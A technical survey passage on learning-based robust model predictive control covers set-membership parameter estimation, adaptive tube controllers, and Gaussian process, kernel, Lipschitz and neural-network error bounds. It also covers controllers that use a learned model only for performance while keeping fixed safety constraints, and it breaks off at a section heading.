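The ranking argument limits how often a disturbance exceeds the bound, but not by how much. Bujarbaruah (2022), in *Robust Model Predictive Control with Data-Driven Learning*, illustrates the problem with the samples −1, 0.5, 1 and −0.2. These are equally likely under two distributions that each spread 80 percent of their probability evenly between −1 and 1. One has the rest at absolute values between 1 and 2, the other between 1 and 11. To keep the failure probability at 10 percent, the interval must extend to 1.5 on each side under the first distribution and to 6 under the second, and the engineer cannot tell from the data which one applies. The ranking argument still holds, because it averages over possible data sets, while this example concerns a particular one.

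Bujarbaruah assumes that the distribution belongs to a known family with a few unknown parameters. The data give a confidence region for the parameters, and the learned set is the union of the supports for all parameter values in that region, where the *support* is the range of values the disturbance can take. If the disturbance w is uniform between −θ and θ, and m is the largest absolute value among N samples, then θ is at most m/α^(1/N) with probability 1 − α. For 99 samples and α = 0.05, this bound is 3.1 percent larger than m. The enlarged range contains every disturbance that can occur with 95 percent probability, whereas the ranking argument guaranteed only 9 percent for 1,000 steps. The improvement comes entirely from the assumed family, so if the true distribution includes rare gusts, an extra 3 percent may be far too little.

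In simulations, a two-state system repeated a 20-step task 30 times, and the controller updated its disturbance set between repetitions. Bujarbaruah compared the method with the *convex hull* of past samples, the smallest convex set that contains them. For uniform noise and α = 0.05, the learned set missed new disturbances 94 percent less often than the convex hull on average. Its extra caution made the cost up to 13 percent higher in early repetitions than with a controller that knew the true support, but the difference fell below 0.5 percent after five repetitions. With α = 0.7, the early extra cost was at most 0.3 percent, but the set missed disturbances more often.

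For a normal distribution cut off at three standard deviations, the confidence regions are only approximate, because Bujarbaruah obtains them by repeatedly resampling the data. The method assumes that a feasible plan exists at the start of every repetition. If the new set is too large for one to exist, the engineer has to accept a higher α. Bujarbaruah also used the approach to learn the range of a camera's measurement errors for a robot arm that plays cup-and-ball, and tested it on the real robot.

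### Ruling out models that contradict the data

Set-membership estimation separates model error from noise. The engineer writes the dynamics with unknown parameters, assumes a bound on the noise and keeps exactly the parameter values that could have produced the data. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (2022) describes the result as a sequence of feasible parameter sets, each contained in the one before.

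Take the system x⁺ = θx + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and θ between 0.9 and 1.2. The engineer observes x = 1, u = 0 and x⁺ = 1.15. The noise changes x⁺ by at most 0.1, so θ must lie between 1.05 and 1.25. The prior range narrows this to [1.05, 1.2]. The input does not affect how informative the observation is, because its effect is known. For example, u = −0.5 and x⁺ = 0.65 would give the same interval.

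Next, the engineer observes x = 0.5, u = 0 and x⁺ = 0.52. This means 0.5θ lies between 0.42 and 0.62, so θ lies between 0.84 and 1.24. Every value in [1.05, 1.2] is within this range, so the observation removes nothing. In general, an observation at state x confines θ to an interval of width 0.2/|x|. The width is 0.2 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 0.1, and at x = 0 the observation contains no information about θ. A controller that keeps the state close to zero therefore learns little about θ.

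Noise also affects how much an observation reveals, and the most informative observations are those with noise close to its bound. If the true θ is 1.1, an observation at x = 1 with w = −0.09 gives the interval [0.91, 1.11], which cuts the remaining set to [1.05, 1.11]. With w = 0, the interval would be [1, 1.2], which removes nothing.

With several parameters, each coordinate of a transition confines them to the region between two parallel planes. The intersection of these regions can keep gaining faces, so practical methods enclose it in a simpler shape. *A robust adaptive model predictive control framework for nonlinear uncertain systems* (Köhler, Kötting and colleagues, 2019) uses a cube. At each step, the method intersects the current cube with the constraints from a fixed number of recent transitions, then finds the smallest and largest remaining value of each parameter. For p parameters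 this takes 2p linear programs, which require little computation compared with the planning problem.

*Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) gives conditions under which the set shrinks to the true parameters with probability 1. The noise bound must be tight, meaning that the noise comes close to it. The inputs must also be *persistently exciting*, meaning that they keep moving the system in enough different ways to reveal every parameter. Earlier proofs required the exact intersection, but the paper shows that simpler enclosing sets can also converge. Designing a controller that chooses informative inputs is a separate problem.

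### Planning for every remaining model

The simplest way to use the parameter set is to convert it into a disturbance set. Before any data arrive, the middle of the range for θ is 1.05. A model with this value is wrong by at most 0.15|x|, so for |x| ≤ 1 the model error and the noise add up to at most 0.25. Ignoring input limits, a gain that cancels each deviation in one step allows the nominal state to go up to 0.75. After the observation at x = 1, the middle of the range is 1.125, the total disturbance is at most 0.175, and the limit on the nominal state rises to 0.825. If θ were known exactly, the limit would be 0.9.

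This conversion is needlessly conservative because it uses the model error at |x| = 1 for every step. If the real state stays within 0.4 of zero, the model error after the first observation is at most 0.03. *Robust adaptive MPC* accounts for this by computing the tube from the parameter set. Each cross-section of the tube must contain every state that any remaining model and any allowed noise can produce from the previous cross-section.

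*Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Tanaskovic and colleagues, who combined set-membership updates with robust MPC in 2014. In 2019, Lorenzen, Cannon and Allgöwer added homothetic tubes and terminal conditions for linear systems and proved recursive feasibility, constraint satisfaction and stability.

Köhler and colleagues extended the approach to nonlinear systems of the form x⁺ = f(x, u) + G(x, u)θ + d, where d is bounded noise. The functions f and G may be nonlinear, but the unknown parameters must enter linearly. The planner tracks the tube with a single number s, which follows

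s_k₊₁ = ρ·s_k + w̃(x̄_k, ū_k, s_k).

The factor ρ describes how quickly feedback shrinks old deviations, and w̃ is the largest new deviation that the remaining parameters and the noise can cause near the planned state. To get a tight value of w̃, the planner has to check the corners of the parameter cube, which takes 2ᵖ⁻¹ constraints per step for p parameters, or 512 for ten. A looser formula needs only one constraint per step but gives a wider tube.

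The theory places few limits on the initial uncertainty, but the terminal set can require it to be small. In the paper's numerical example, prior knowledge confined each of two parameters to an interval of width 0.02 around a value close to 1. Köhler and colleagues explain that they kept the uncertainty this small mainly because their simple condition for the terminal set is conservative.

### Why the parameter set must not gain new values

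The proof of recursive feasibility again shifts the old plan by one step. If the new parameter set lies inside the old one, the old tube still contains every state that the remaining models can produce. The shifted plan can repeat the last cross-section at its end, because the terminal condition ensures that every remaining model keeps the system inside it. Köhler and colleagues require each parameter set to lie within its predecessor and to contain the true parameters.

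Set-membership estimation meets these requirements by intersecting sets. Replacing the old set with a new estimate may violate them, even if the new estimate is more precise. Suppose further data have narrowed θ to [1.05, 1.15], the input is limited to |u| ≤ 0.25 and the state is at its limit of 1. The input −0.25 is just enough to keep the state within its limit, since the worst possible next state is 1.15 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 1. If a new estimation method then gives the narrower interval [1.08, 1.17], the worst next state becomes 1.02 and the planner has no feasible input. If both intervals are valid, θ must lie in their intersection, [1.08, 1.15], and the old input remains safe. Gaussian process bounds can cause the same problem, and intersecting successive bounds is a common remedy.

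Simplifying a set can also break the nesting. Suppose two parameters initially lie between −1 and 1, and data narrow the first to [0.5, 1] and the second to [−0.8, 0.8]. A square centred on this region has a half-width of 0.8 and extends from −0.05 to 1.55 in the first parameter, beyond the old limit of 1. Köhler and colleagues move the centre back until the new square fits inside the old one. Here it then covers −0.6 to 1 in the first parameter. The square still contains every value consistent with the data, but it loses most of the information gained about the first parameter.

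When parameters change over time, an old observation gradually becomes less informative about their current values. If θ can drift by 0.01 per step, the interval [1.05, 1.2] must widen to [0.95, 1.3] after ten steps without new data, although the prior range still rules out values above 1.2. The planner must also let the parameter set grow along its horizon. Köhler and colleagues describe such an extension and note that it complicates the proof of recursive feasibility.

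### Two adaptive tube controllers from 2026

Most robust adaptive MPC methods assume an initial parameter set that contains the true system but provide no way to obtain it. Lei and colleagues construct this set from data for linear systems with unknown A and B. The controller first collects data under an exploratory policy that adds random inputs. Least-squares estimation then gives a model and an error radius that is valid for a finite number of samples. The radius shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

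The controller encloses the region within this radius in a box and intersects each new box with the previous set. The intersection contains the true parameters only if all the boxes do, so the radius must be valid at every step at once. Lei and colleagues give a radius that meets this condition with probability at least 1 − δ. With that probability, the planning problem remains feasible and the constraints hold at every later step. The planning problem is still convex, but it needs second-order cone constraints, which limit the length of a vector, as well as linear ones.

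These results assume that the engineer knows a bound on the noise, and that the noise is independent from step to step, with zero mean and a known minimum variance. The controller must keep adding random inputs, and the tube must leave room for them. A single feedback gain must also stabilise every model in the initial set. The formula for the error radius includes the size of the true parameters, so the engineer must already have an upper limit on the size of the parameters the method is meant to learn. The published test is a simulation of an unstable two-state system with noise and random inputs of up to 0.1 each. Its trajectory satisfied all the constraints, but one simulated example is little evidence of how much data a larger system would need.

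A common gain may not exist. Consider x⁺ = 2x + bu, where b lies between 0.5 and 2. To stabilise the system, a gain K must make 2 + bK smaller than 1 in absolute value. This requires K between −6 and −2 for b = 0.5, and between −1.5 and −0.5 for b = 2. These ranges do not overlap, so no fixed gain stabilises both systems, even though each is easy to stabilise on its own.

In *Adaptive Tube MPC*, Dey and Bhasin (2026) avoid this requirement by recomputing the gain, the tube shape and the terminal set for the current model estimate. Each new gain must satisfy a compatibility condition with the previous one, and they use this condition to prove stability. These changes can make the new planning problem infeasible. If that happens, the controller returns to the previous estimate and gain, and enlarges the new parameter set just enough to include that estimate. The enlarged set still lies inside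 the old one, so the shifted old plan is still feasible.

Dey and Bhasin replace the common gain with the condition that every model in the initial set has a terminal set that withstands the entire initial model error as an added disturbance. The example with b fails this test too. If the estimate is b = 1 and the true value is 2, the error in the input's effect can be as large as the effect the model predicts, so the controller has nothing left to correct it with. The method therefore covers some model sets that have no common gain, but the initial uncertainty still has to be moderate.

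In a simulated two-state system with three uncertain coefficients, the adaptive controller had a smaller tube and a lower cumulative cost than a standard homothetic tube controller. But it must repeatedly compute invariant sets while it runs, and the parameter set may gain corners with each update. Dey and Bhasin suggest capping the number of corners and leave the computational burden to future work.

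### When the assumed noise bound is wrong

All the set-membership guarantees depend on the noise bound, which also determines which parameters remain. Suppose the true θ is 1.1, its prior range is [0.9, 1.2], and the noise actually stays within 0.1.

If the engineer assumes a bound of 0.5, the controller learns nothing about θ, because every observation at x = 1 leaves an interval that extends at least from 0.7 to 1.5, which contains the whole prior range. With an assumed bound of 0.12, data at x = 1 can eventually locate θ to within 0.02 on either side, but no closer. In general, the remaining uncertainty on either side is the amount by which the assumed bound exceeds the true one, divided by |x|. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* also derives convergence rates for the case in which the bound is not exact.

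A bound that is too small is more dangerous. Suppose the engineer assumes 0.05. An observation at x = 1 with w = 0.09 leaves the interval [1.14, 1.2], which is narrow but excludes the true value, and the controller continues to plan with it. If a later observation at x = 1 has w = −0.08, θ must also lie between 0.97 and 1.07, so no value remains. Dey and Bhasin prove that the set cannot become empty if the assumed bounds hold. An empty set therefore shows that some assumption is false, though it may be the prior range or the form of the model rather than the noise bound.

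The parameter set may become empty too late to prevent a constraint violation. Suppose a steady wind pushes the system by 0.08 at every step. While the state remains at 1, each observation gives the same interval for θ, [1.13, 1.23], so no contradiction appears. Later, at x = 0, the controller may choose u = 0.95 because the predicted next state is at most 1. The system reaches 1.03 and breaks its constraint. The parameter set becomes empty only at that step, because at x = 0 no value of θ is consistent with a push of 0.08.

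Since data can refute a noise bound in this way but never confirm one, it makes sense to choose a bound somewhat above the largest plausible noise. In the example, a bound of 0.12 instead of 0.1 eventually lowers the limit on the nominal state from 0.9 to 0.86, because the planner must allow for 0.12 of noise and 0.02 of remaining model error. This slightly tighter limit is preferable to the risk of a bound of 0.05, under which the controller can break its constraints while appearing safe in every calculation.

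## Learning disturbances that depend on the state: Gaussian processes and neural networks

Set-membership estimation suits model errors of a known form with a few unknown coefficients, which the airflow under a landing drone does not have. An engineer can instead fit one set to all past prediction errors, but that set must cover the largest error anywhere in the allowed region. The extra acceleration from ground effect falls from 0.65 metres per second squared at a height of half a rotor diameter to 0.038 at two diameters, so a set large enough for landing is 17 times as large as necessary there.

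Linear models of a pendulum have the same weakness. They replace sin θ by the angle θ, which causes an error of 0.0002 at 0.1 radians from upright and 0.16 at 1 radian. If a single bound covers both angles, the planner must assume an error at 0.1 radians that is almost a thousand times the real one.

### Learning the missing part of the model

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, split the dynamics into a known part h, which takes the place of the model f, and an unknown part g:

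x⁺ = h(x, u) + g(x, u).

Each residual y = x⁺ − h(x, u) is then a noisy measurement of g at one state and input. In their pendulum experiment, h is a linear model that omits friction and underestimates the mass. A backup controller collects the first 25 measurements inside a small safe region around the upright position. Each state coordinate has its own statistical model of g.

That model is a *Gaussian process* (GP), which treats g as a random draw from a large family of functions. The engineer describes the family with a *kernel* k(z, z′), the covariance between the values of g at two inputs z and z′, where z stands for the state and input together. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, a review of the field, name the squared-exponential kernel as the customary choice. With a prior variance of 1 it is

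k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the *length scale*, the distance over which g changes noticeably. After N measurements, the GP predicts g at a new input z with mean μ and variance σ²:

μ(z) = k_N(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y
σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k_N(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k_N(z).

The vector y holds the N residuals, and k_N(z) holds the covariances between the new input z and each measured input, so measurements near z count most. The matrix K holds the covariances among the measured inputs, and its inverse prevents near-duplicates from counting as separate evidence. The assumed noise variance λ keeps the mean from fitting every measurement exactly. In the second line, k(z, z) is the variance before any data arrive, and the rest is how much the data reduce it.

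Suppose there is one measurement, y = 0.5, with λ = 0.01. If ρ is the correlation between the new input and the measured one, the formulas reduce to μ = 0.5ρ/1.01 and σ² = 1 − ρ²/1.01. The standard deviation is 0.1 at the measured input, 0.172 at a correlation of 0.99 (0.14 length scales away), and 0.445 at a correlation of 0.9 (0.46 length scales away). Three length scales away, the mean is almost zero and the standard deviation almost 1, so the prediction is essentially the original model h with its original uncertainty.

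The formula for σ² does not include the residuals, so a measurement of 50 instead of 0.5 would not change the error bar, though it would suggest that the kernel is wrong. Engineers usually choose the length scale and variances by maximising the likelihood of the data. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this optimisation is nonconvex and may stop at an unreliable local solution.

### From an error bar to a safety bound

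If g really were a random draw from the chosen family, it would lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean with 95 percent probability at any single input. A safety proof needs a different statement. A real drone has one fixed ground effect, and the planner may choose any allowed state, so the bound has to hold at all inputs at once. It should also survive new data:

P(|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z) for all z and all N) ≥ 1 − p.

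The probability here is over the measurement noise. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove such a bound for functions in the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. This space contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel, each centred on a different input, and the limits of such sums. Each function in it has a *norm*, which measures its complexity, and the engineer must know an upper bound B on the norm of g. The noise must be *R-sub-Gaussian*, which means that, given everything that happened before, it has zero mean and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise that never exceeds R in size meets this condition, but a steady wind does not because its mean is not zero.

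For λ up to 1, the factor is

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/p)).

*A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (Dubied, Lahr and colleagues, 2025) gives this corrected form. The formula printed by Fiedler and colleagues omits the factor 1/√λ that appears in their proof, so the bounds in their experiments may be too narrow.

The term B covers the error that would remain without noise, and the rest covers the effect of the noise. The determinant grows quickly when measurements come from new locations and slowly when they repeat earlier locations. Earlier theorems replaced the determinant with the largest value that any data set of the same size could produce. Fiedler and colleagues compute it from the data actually collected, which makes the bound tighter and easier to compute.

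In the one-point example, let B = 2, R = 0.1 and p = 0.01. Then β = 2 + √(ln 101 + 2 ln 100) = 5.72. The bound is ±0.98 at a correlation of 0.99 and ±2.54 at 0.9. The second bound is looser than the ±2 that holds without any data, because a norm of at most 2 implies |g| ≤ 2 under this kernel.

After the controller adds μ to its model, the remaining disturbance at each state is at most βσ plus the outside noise. Robust MPC still needs a hard limit on that noise, so Dubied and colleagues assume it is bounded as well as sub-Gaussian. Because the GP bound holds for every N at once, the controller can intersect successive bounds to keep them nested without lowering the probability that they hold.

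Fiedler and colleagues used their bound in an existing robust MPC scheme for a mass on a spring with unknown friction. Before training, the friction term was known to lie between −7 and 7. Training a GP on 100 measurements gave the planner much larger sets of permitted nominal states over a nine-step horizon, without any changes to the scheme itself.

In many experiments, researchers set β by hand, often to 2 or 3, instead of using the formula. Koller and colleagues prove safety for a valid β, then fix it at 2 in their experiments because the theoretical value can be conservative. Setting β to 2 in the one-point example would shrink the bound by almost two thirds. The controller may still work well, but the proof no longer applies to it. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody can derive a hand-set β from physical properties of the system, whereas B, R and p each have a meaning.

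### The norm is rarely known

B can be interpreted, but engineers seldom know its value. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The simplest function that equals 1 at both has a norm of 1.03, while the simplest function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of 4.5, or 14 if the correlation is 0.99. The norm increases with both a function's size and how abruptly it changes. Engineers cannot look it up or measure it directly, as they could a maximum force or slope.

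Data can show that the norm is large but not that it is small, because g may have a narrow spike between two measurements. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reviews the known formulas for the norm and finds that they generally yield lower bounds, not the upper bound that a safety proof requires. The paper concerns algorithms that use the same GP bound to tune a system by trial while avoiding unsafe settings. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that typical engineering knowledge cannot currently supply B, and cites experiments in which setting B too small led to significant safety violations.

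Dubied and colleagues suggest estimating a lower bound from data and adding a margin. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety for an algorithm that overestimates the norm from data. Any such proof needs further assumptions about g.

The kernel can also be wrong. Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With the correct kernel, the bound held in every trial. They then gave the GP a length scale of 0.5 for functions with a length scale of 0.2. With p = 0.01, the bound failed in more than 1 percent of trials for 6 of the 50 functions, although the formula error may explain part of this. A length scale that is too short is less dangerous, because its function space contains all the functions with longer length scales. But their norm can be larger in that space, so B may have to increase. The paper also gives a wider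 bound for a kernel that differs from the true one by a known amount, and this bound held in every trial.

### Bounds that need no noise distribution

Real noise is often correlated or biased. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, replace the statistical assumption with a limit E² on the sum of the squared noise values. The noise may otherwise take any form, including a constant push in one direction. They ask for the largest value that g(z) could have, given the data, the norm bound B and this limit. For any positive number λ, a valid bound is μ(z) ± βσ(z), with μ and σ from the GP formulas and

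β² = B² + E²/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

The last term is the complexity that any function needs to explain the data, so more complicated data leave g less freedom elsewhere. Lahr and colleagues prove that choosing λ separately for each input, and for the upper and lower bounds, gives the exact worst case. Each choice is a search over one number, which the controller can stop early because every λ gives a valid bound.

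The table compares the bounds in the one-point example. For the last two rows, the noise is at most 0.1 in size, so E = 0.1.

| Bound | Half-width at correlation 0.9 | Half-width at correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2, set by hand | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Fiedler and colleagues, 99 percent probability | 2.54 | 0.98 |
| Lahr and colleagues, λ = 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Lahr and colleagues, best λ | 0.93 | 0.37 |

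The hand-set value is close to the exact bound only because B happens to be 2. If B were 5, the exact half-width at a correlation of 0.9 would be 2.26, more than twice the hand-set value.

Lahr and colleagues compared the bounds on 1,000 random functions with up to 1,000 measurements each. Their bounds were much tighter than the probabilistic one when there were few measurements, but the probabilistic bound became tighter when there were many, because independent errors average out and a worst-case analysis cannot assume this. If the noise is in fact correlated, the probabilistic bound continues to shrink with more data but may no longer contain the true function. The new bound also does not allow two measurements at the same input, and it still requires B.

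A tighter bound is possible if a limit applies to each noise value separately. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) computes the optimal one by convex optimisation. In a test with data on a grid, the average distance between the upper and lower bounds was 20 for this method, 49 for a simpler closed-form bound and 1,090 for a GP bound. Doubling the assumed B widened the optimal bound by 20 percent and the GP bound by 98 percent. Since engineers have to guess B generously, this difference in sensitivity may matter more than the widths themselves. However, the optimisation has about as many variables as there are measurements, and Lahr and colleagues point out that its result is valid only once the solver has finished.

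An engineer can avoid the norm entirely by assuming a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how fast g can change with distance. If each noise value is at most ε, every measurement confines g(z) to

y_i − ε − L‖z − z_i‖ ≤ g(z) ≤ y_i + ε + L‖z − z_i‖,

and the true value lies in the intersection of these intervals. *Kinky inference* is a family of methods built on this idea. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, a residual of 0.5 measured 0.3 units away puts g between 0.1 and 0.9. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes a Lipschitz-based method because the assumption is easier to relate to a physical system. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that L is about as hard to estimate from data as the norm. The method also needs measurements close to every state that the planner might use. Ten measurements along each axis amount to 100 in two dimensions and a million in six.

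### Neural networks

A neural network can learn g from far more data than an exact GP can, but it doesn't come with an error bound. A common substitute is to train an *ensemble* of networks from different random starting points and use the spread of their predictions as the error bar. Agreement between the networks doesn't prove that their predictions of g are accurate, because networks trained on the same calm flights may all make the same mistake in strong wind.

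An engineer can calibrate the ensemble spread on flights not used for training. The engineer divides the network's error on each of 99 held-out residuals by the spread at that input, then takes the largest of the 99 ratios. By the ranking argument, an exchangeable new case has a larger ratio with probability at most 1/100. Multiplying the spread by that ratio therefore gives a bound that varies with the state. The guarantee holds for the real system however poor the network is, but only on average over the conditions in the held-out data. If only one measurement in 200 comes from just above the ground, the bound could fail every time there and still meet the 1 percent limit overall.

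Verification software can compute a range that contains a neural network's output for every input in a box, or a limit on how fast the output can change. Neural Lander limits this rate during training. These bounds concern only the network and hold even if it predicts the real disturbance badly. Planners that verify a safe path through learned neural dynamics, some of them on graphics processors, therefore need a separate bound on the model's error before the result applies to the real system.

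A Lipschitz constant for g supplies one. If ĝ is the network and L̂ its verified constant, then for any measurement i

|g(z) − ĝ(z)| ≤ |y_i − ĝ(z_i)| + ε + (L + L̂)‖z − z_i‖.

With a measured error of 0.05, noise of at most 0.02, and L and L̂ both equal to 0.5, the network is wrong by at most 0.17 at a distance of 0.1. Verification provides L̂, but L is again an assumption about the real system.

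### Learned Koopman models

*Koopman models* simplify nonlinear dynamics by describing the state with more numbers. For example, a model might track both x and x² and learn how the pair changes at each step. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Higuchi and Sato, 2026) fits a *bilinear* version by least squares. This model is linear in the extended state and includes products of that state with the inputs, which usually makes it more accurate than a purely linear one.

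The predicted values may be inconsistent with each other. A model that tracks x and x² may predict 0.5 and 0.3, which no state can produce because 0.5² is 0.25. An error bound measured on real states does not cover predictions that start from such a pair. Higuchi and Sato therefore recover the ordinary state after each step and recompute the extended state from it. They thus avoid an assumption in earlier work that the chosen functions stay consistent by themselves, which is hard to ensure for an unknown system.

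They choose a box for the prediction errors using one data set and test it on another. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new error lies in the box is at least the fraction of test errors inside it minus √(ln(2/δ)/(2K)), where K is the number of test samples. With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.01, the subtracted term is 0.016, so even if every test error lies in the box, the guaranteed coverage is only 98.4 percent. The inequality is loose in this case. The scenario calculation for a fixed box would guarantee more than 99.9 percent from the same result.

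Higuchi and Sato's proofs of constraint satisfaction and recursive feasibility assume that every error stays in the box. They acknowledge that the test establishes this only with some probability, and only for independently sampled states and inputs, not for the states that the controller visits. They add that many Koopman-based controllers share this limitation. In their experiments the box is the same everywhere, so the error bound does not vary with the state even though the model does. They mention recent bounds that vary with the state and input as a possible extension.

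### What more data costs

Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen (2019), in *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees*, say that a main obstacle to using GPs in MPC is that computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, N. The cubic growth comes from factorising the N × N matrix K + λI. After that, each mean prediction takes about N multiplications and each variance prediction about N². Going from 150 to 1,500 measurements therefore multiplies the computation for training by 1,000, for each variance by 100 and for each mean by 10.

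A robust planner needs the GP variance at every step of the horizon, because the constraint margins depend on it. With 20 steps, six outputs and 1,500 measurements, computing it takes about 270 million multiplications each time the optimiser updates the plan. In a simulation of a quadrotor confined to a vertical plane, the controller of Dubied and colleagues took 51.2 milliseconds in total, including 45.6 for the GP and 5.5 for the quadratic program. A version that kept learning during the flight took 89.1 milliseconds.

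The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer measurements. Koller and colleagues keep at most 150 and choose them by their predicted variance, so that each adds as much information as possible. Fiedler and colleagues note that their bound stays valid for a subset of the data if the kernel's parameters do not change. The bound widens where the removed measurements were informative, which makes the planner more cautious but no less safe. The selection should not depend on the residuals, because a rule that discards surprising measurements would remove evidence that the model is wrong.

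Maiworm and colleagues update the data set while the controller runs, adding points where the prediction error or variance is large. They update the matrix factors instead of recomputing them, which reduces the computation needed to add a point from order N³ to N². Because the choice of points depends on the residuals, the bound of Fiedler and colleagues does not automatically apply. The safety proof of Maiworm and colleagues instead assumes a fixed limit on the prediction error. They change the data set as the system moves because, they warn, a small one may not describe the whole operating range accurately.

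*Sparse* GPs use all the data but summarise them with M representative inputs, where M is much smaller than N. Training then takes about NM² operations and predicting a variance takes about M². With a million measurements and M = 100, predicting a variance takes no more computation than in an exact GP with 100 measurements. But the sparse mean and variance differ from the exact ones, so β alone no longer guarantees a safe bound. Some sparse methods give a variance near zero far from the representative inputs, where the exact GP's variance would be largest. Fiedler and colleagues allow such approximations if their error has a known limit. If the mean is wrong by at most a and the standard deviation by at most b, the safe half-width is β(σ + b) + a, where σ is the sparse standard deviation. With β = 5.72, b = 0.05 adds 0.29 to the half-width.

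## Using the learned model for performance and a fixed bound for safety

An engineer can use a learned model in a safety proof only by bounding its error, and the bound depends on assumptions that are hard to check, such as those about the norm of the unknown function. Aswani and colleagues use the learned model only to predict how well a plan will perform, not to enforce the safety constraints, so its errors can waste time or energy but cannot cause a constraint violation.

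### Two models, one sequence of inputs

The true system is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + g(x, u). The function g is unknown, but a fixed set W contains its value at every allowed state and input. The controller predicts the result of each plan twice. A nominal model leaves g out, and a learned model adds an estimate ĝ, which can come from any statistical method and can change at every time step. From the measured state x, the planner solves:

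choose ū₀, …, ū_N₋₁
to minimise ℓ(x̃₀, ū₀) + … + ℓ(x̃_N₋₁, ū_N₋₁) + V(x̃_N)
so that x̃₀ = x̄₀ = x,
x̃_i₊₁ = Ax̃_i + Bū_i + ĝ(x̃_i, ū_i),
x̄_i₊₁ = Ax̄_i + Bū_i,
x̄_i ∈ X ⊖ R_i, ū_i ∈ U ⊖ KR_i and x̄_N ∈ X_f ⊖ R_N.

The last line contains the tightened constraints of tube MPC. They apply to the nominal trajectory x̄, while the cost depends on the learned trajectory x̃. Both trajectories are computed from the same inputs.

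Suppose the one-state system x⁺ = 1.1x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and |x| ≤ 1, has a constant disturbance of −0.08. Without learning, a controller that aims for 0.5 at the next step reaches 0.42. Once the learned model includes the disturbance, the planner raises the input by 0.08 and the system reaches 0.5.

### Why a bad model cannot break a constraint

Aswani and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if the planning problem has a solution at the current state, then applying that solution's first input leads to a state in X where the problem again has a solution. This holds for every value of g in W.

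The proof shifts the old plan by one step and adds the feedback correction, as in ordinary tube MPC. Since ĝ does not appear in the tightened constraints, it does not affect whether the shifted plan is feasible, only which feasible plan the optimiser selects. If the learned model in the example wrongly predicted a disturbance of −5 at every step, the planner would push the state upward as hard as it could. The controller would perform badly, but the next nominal state could not exceed 0.9, so the real state could not exceed its limit of 1.

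This theorem alone does not guarantee that the system stays close to a target. For that guarantee, Aswani and colleagues also assume that ĝ is continuous and sufficiently small, that the cost is strictly convex, and that the controller without learning would converge if there were no disturbance.

The separation also helps with computation. A nonlinear ĝ can make the full problem nonconvex, but the constraints remain linear, so a linear program can find a safe plan. If the optimiser runs out of time, the controller can apply any plan that meets the constraints, which may reduce performance but not safety.

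### Tests on buildings, a quadrotor and a simulated compressor

In a one-room testbed at Berkeley, the controller estimated the heat from people, equipment and sunlight using only the thermostat's temperature readings. Compared with the existing thermostat control, it reduced energy use by up to 30 percent on warm days and up to 70 percent on cooler days. In a seven-floor building, a variant of the method saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day. Aswani and colleagues report no comparison with MPC without learning for either building, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from the learned model.

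On a quadrotor, the learning controller overshot less and settled faster than linear MPC after a change of target. It also flew close to the ground despite ground effect and caught ping-pong balls that a person threw to it. In the most direct test of the theorem, the researchers deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so that it learned a wrong model, and the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing into the ground.

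Aswani and colleagues also simulated the compressor of a jet engine, which is nonlinear, with a horizon of 100 steps. The learning controller reached its operating point faster than linear MPC and performed as well as nonlinear MPC. It took 0.9 seconds per step, compared with 0.3 for linear MPC and 0.4 for nonlinear MPC. The model's time step was 0.01 seconds, so none of the three could have run in real time with that software. They calculated W from the true nonlinear model here, although they argue that an engineer using their method does not have to model the nonlinearity.

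### The price of a fixed bound

Data never change W in this design, so they never shrink the tube. If the disturbance is again a constant −0.08 and the task is to hold the state as high as possible, the next nominal state can be at most 0.9, so the real state settles at 0.82. The learned model predicts this correctly, but the planner must still leave room for a disturbance of +0.1 that never occurs. A controller that knew the disturbance exactly could hold the state at 1.

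More data do not remove this loss. Aswani and colleagues prove that if the data are informative enough and ĝ converges to g, the controller's inputs converge to those of an MPC that uses the true dynamics only in its cost and has the same tightened constraints.

They keep the constraints fixed partly to protect against a wrong model. They also point out that using the learned model in the constraints could make the margin larger, because the margin would then have to cover the difference between g and ĝ. If g and ĝ can each lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, that difference can be as large as 0.2. This argument applies only if the engineer has no better bound on the difference. The Gaussian process and Lipschitz bounds provide one when their assumptions hold.

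Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) object in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that a safety model fixed in advance restricts exploration at best, and at worst fails to keep the real system safe. An engineer could use recorded data to choose a smaller W between runs, but then safety would again depend on learning.

### Filtering the inputs of a learning agent

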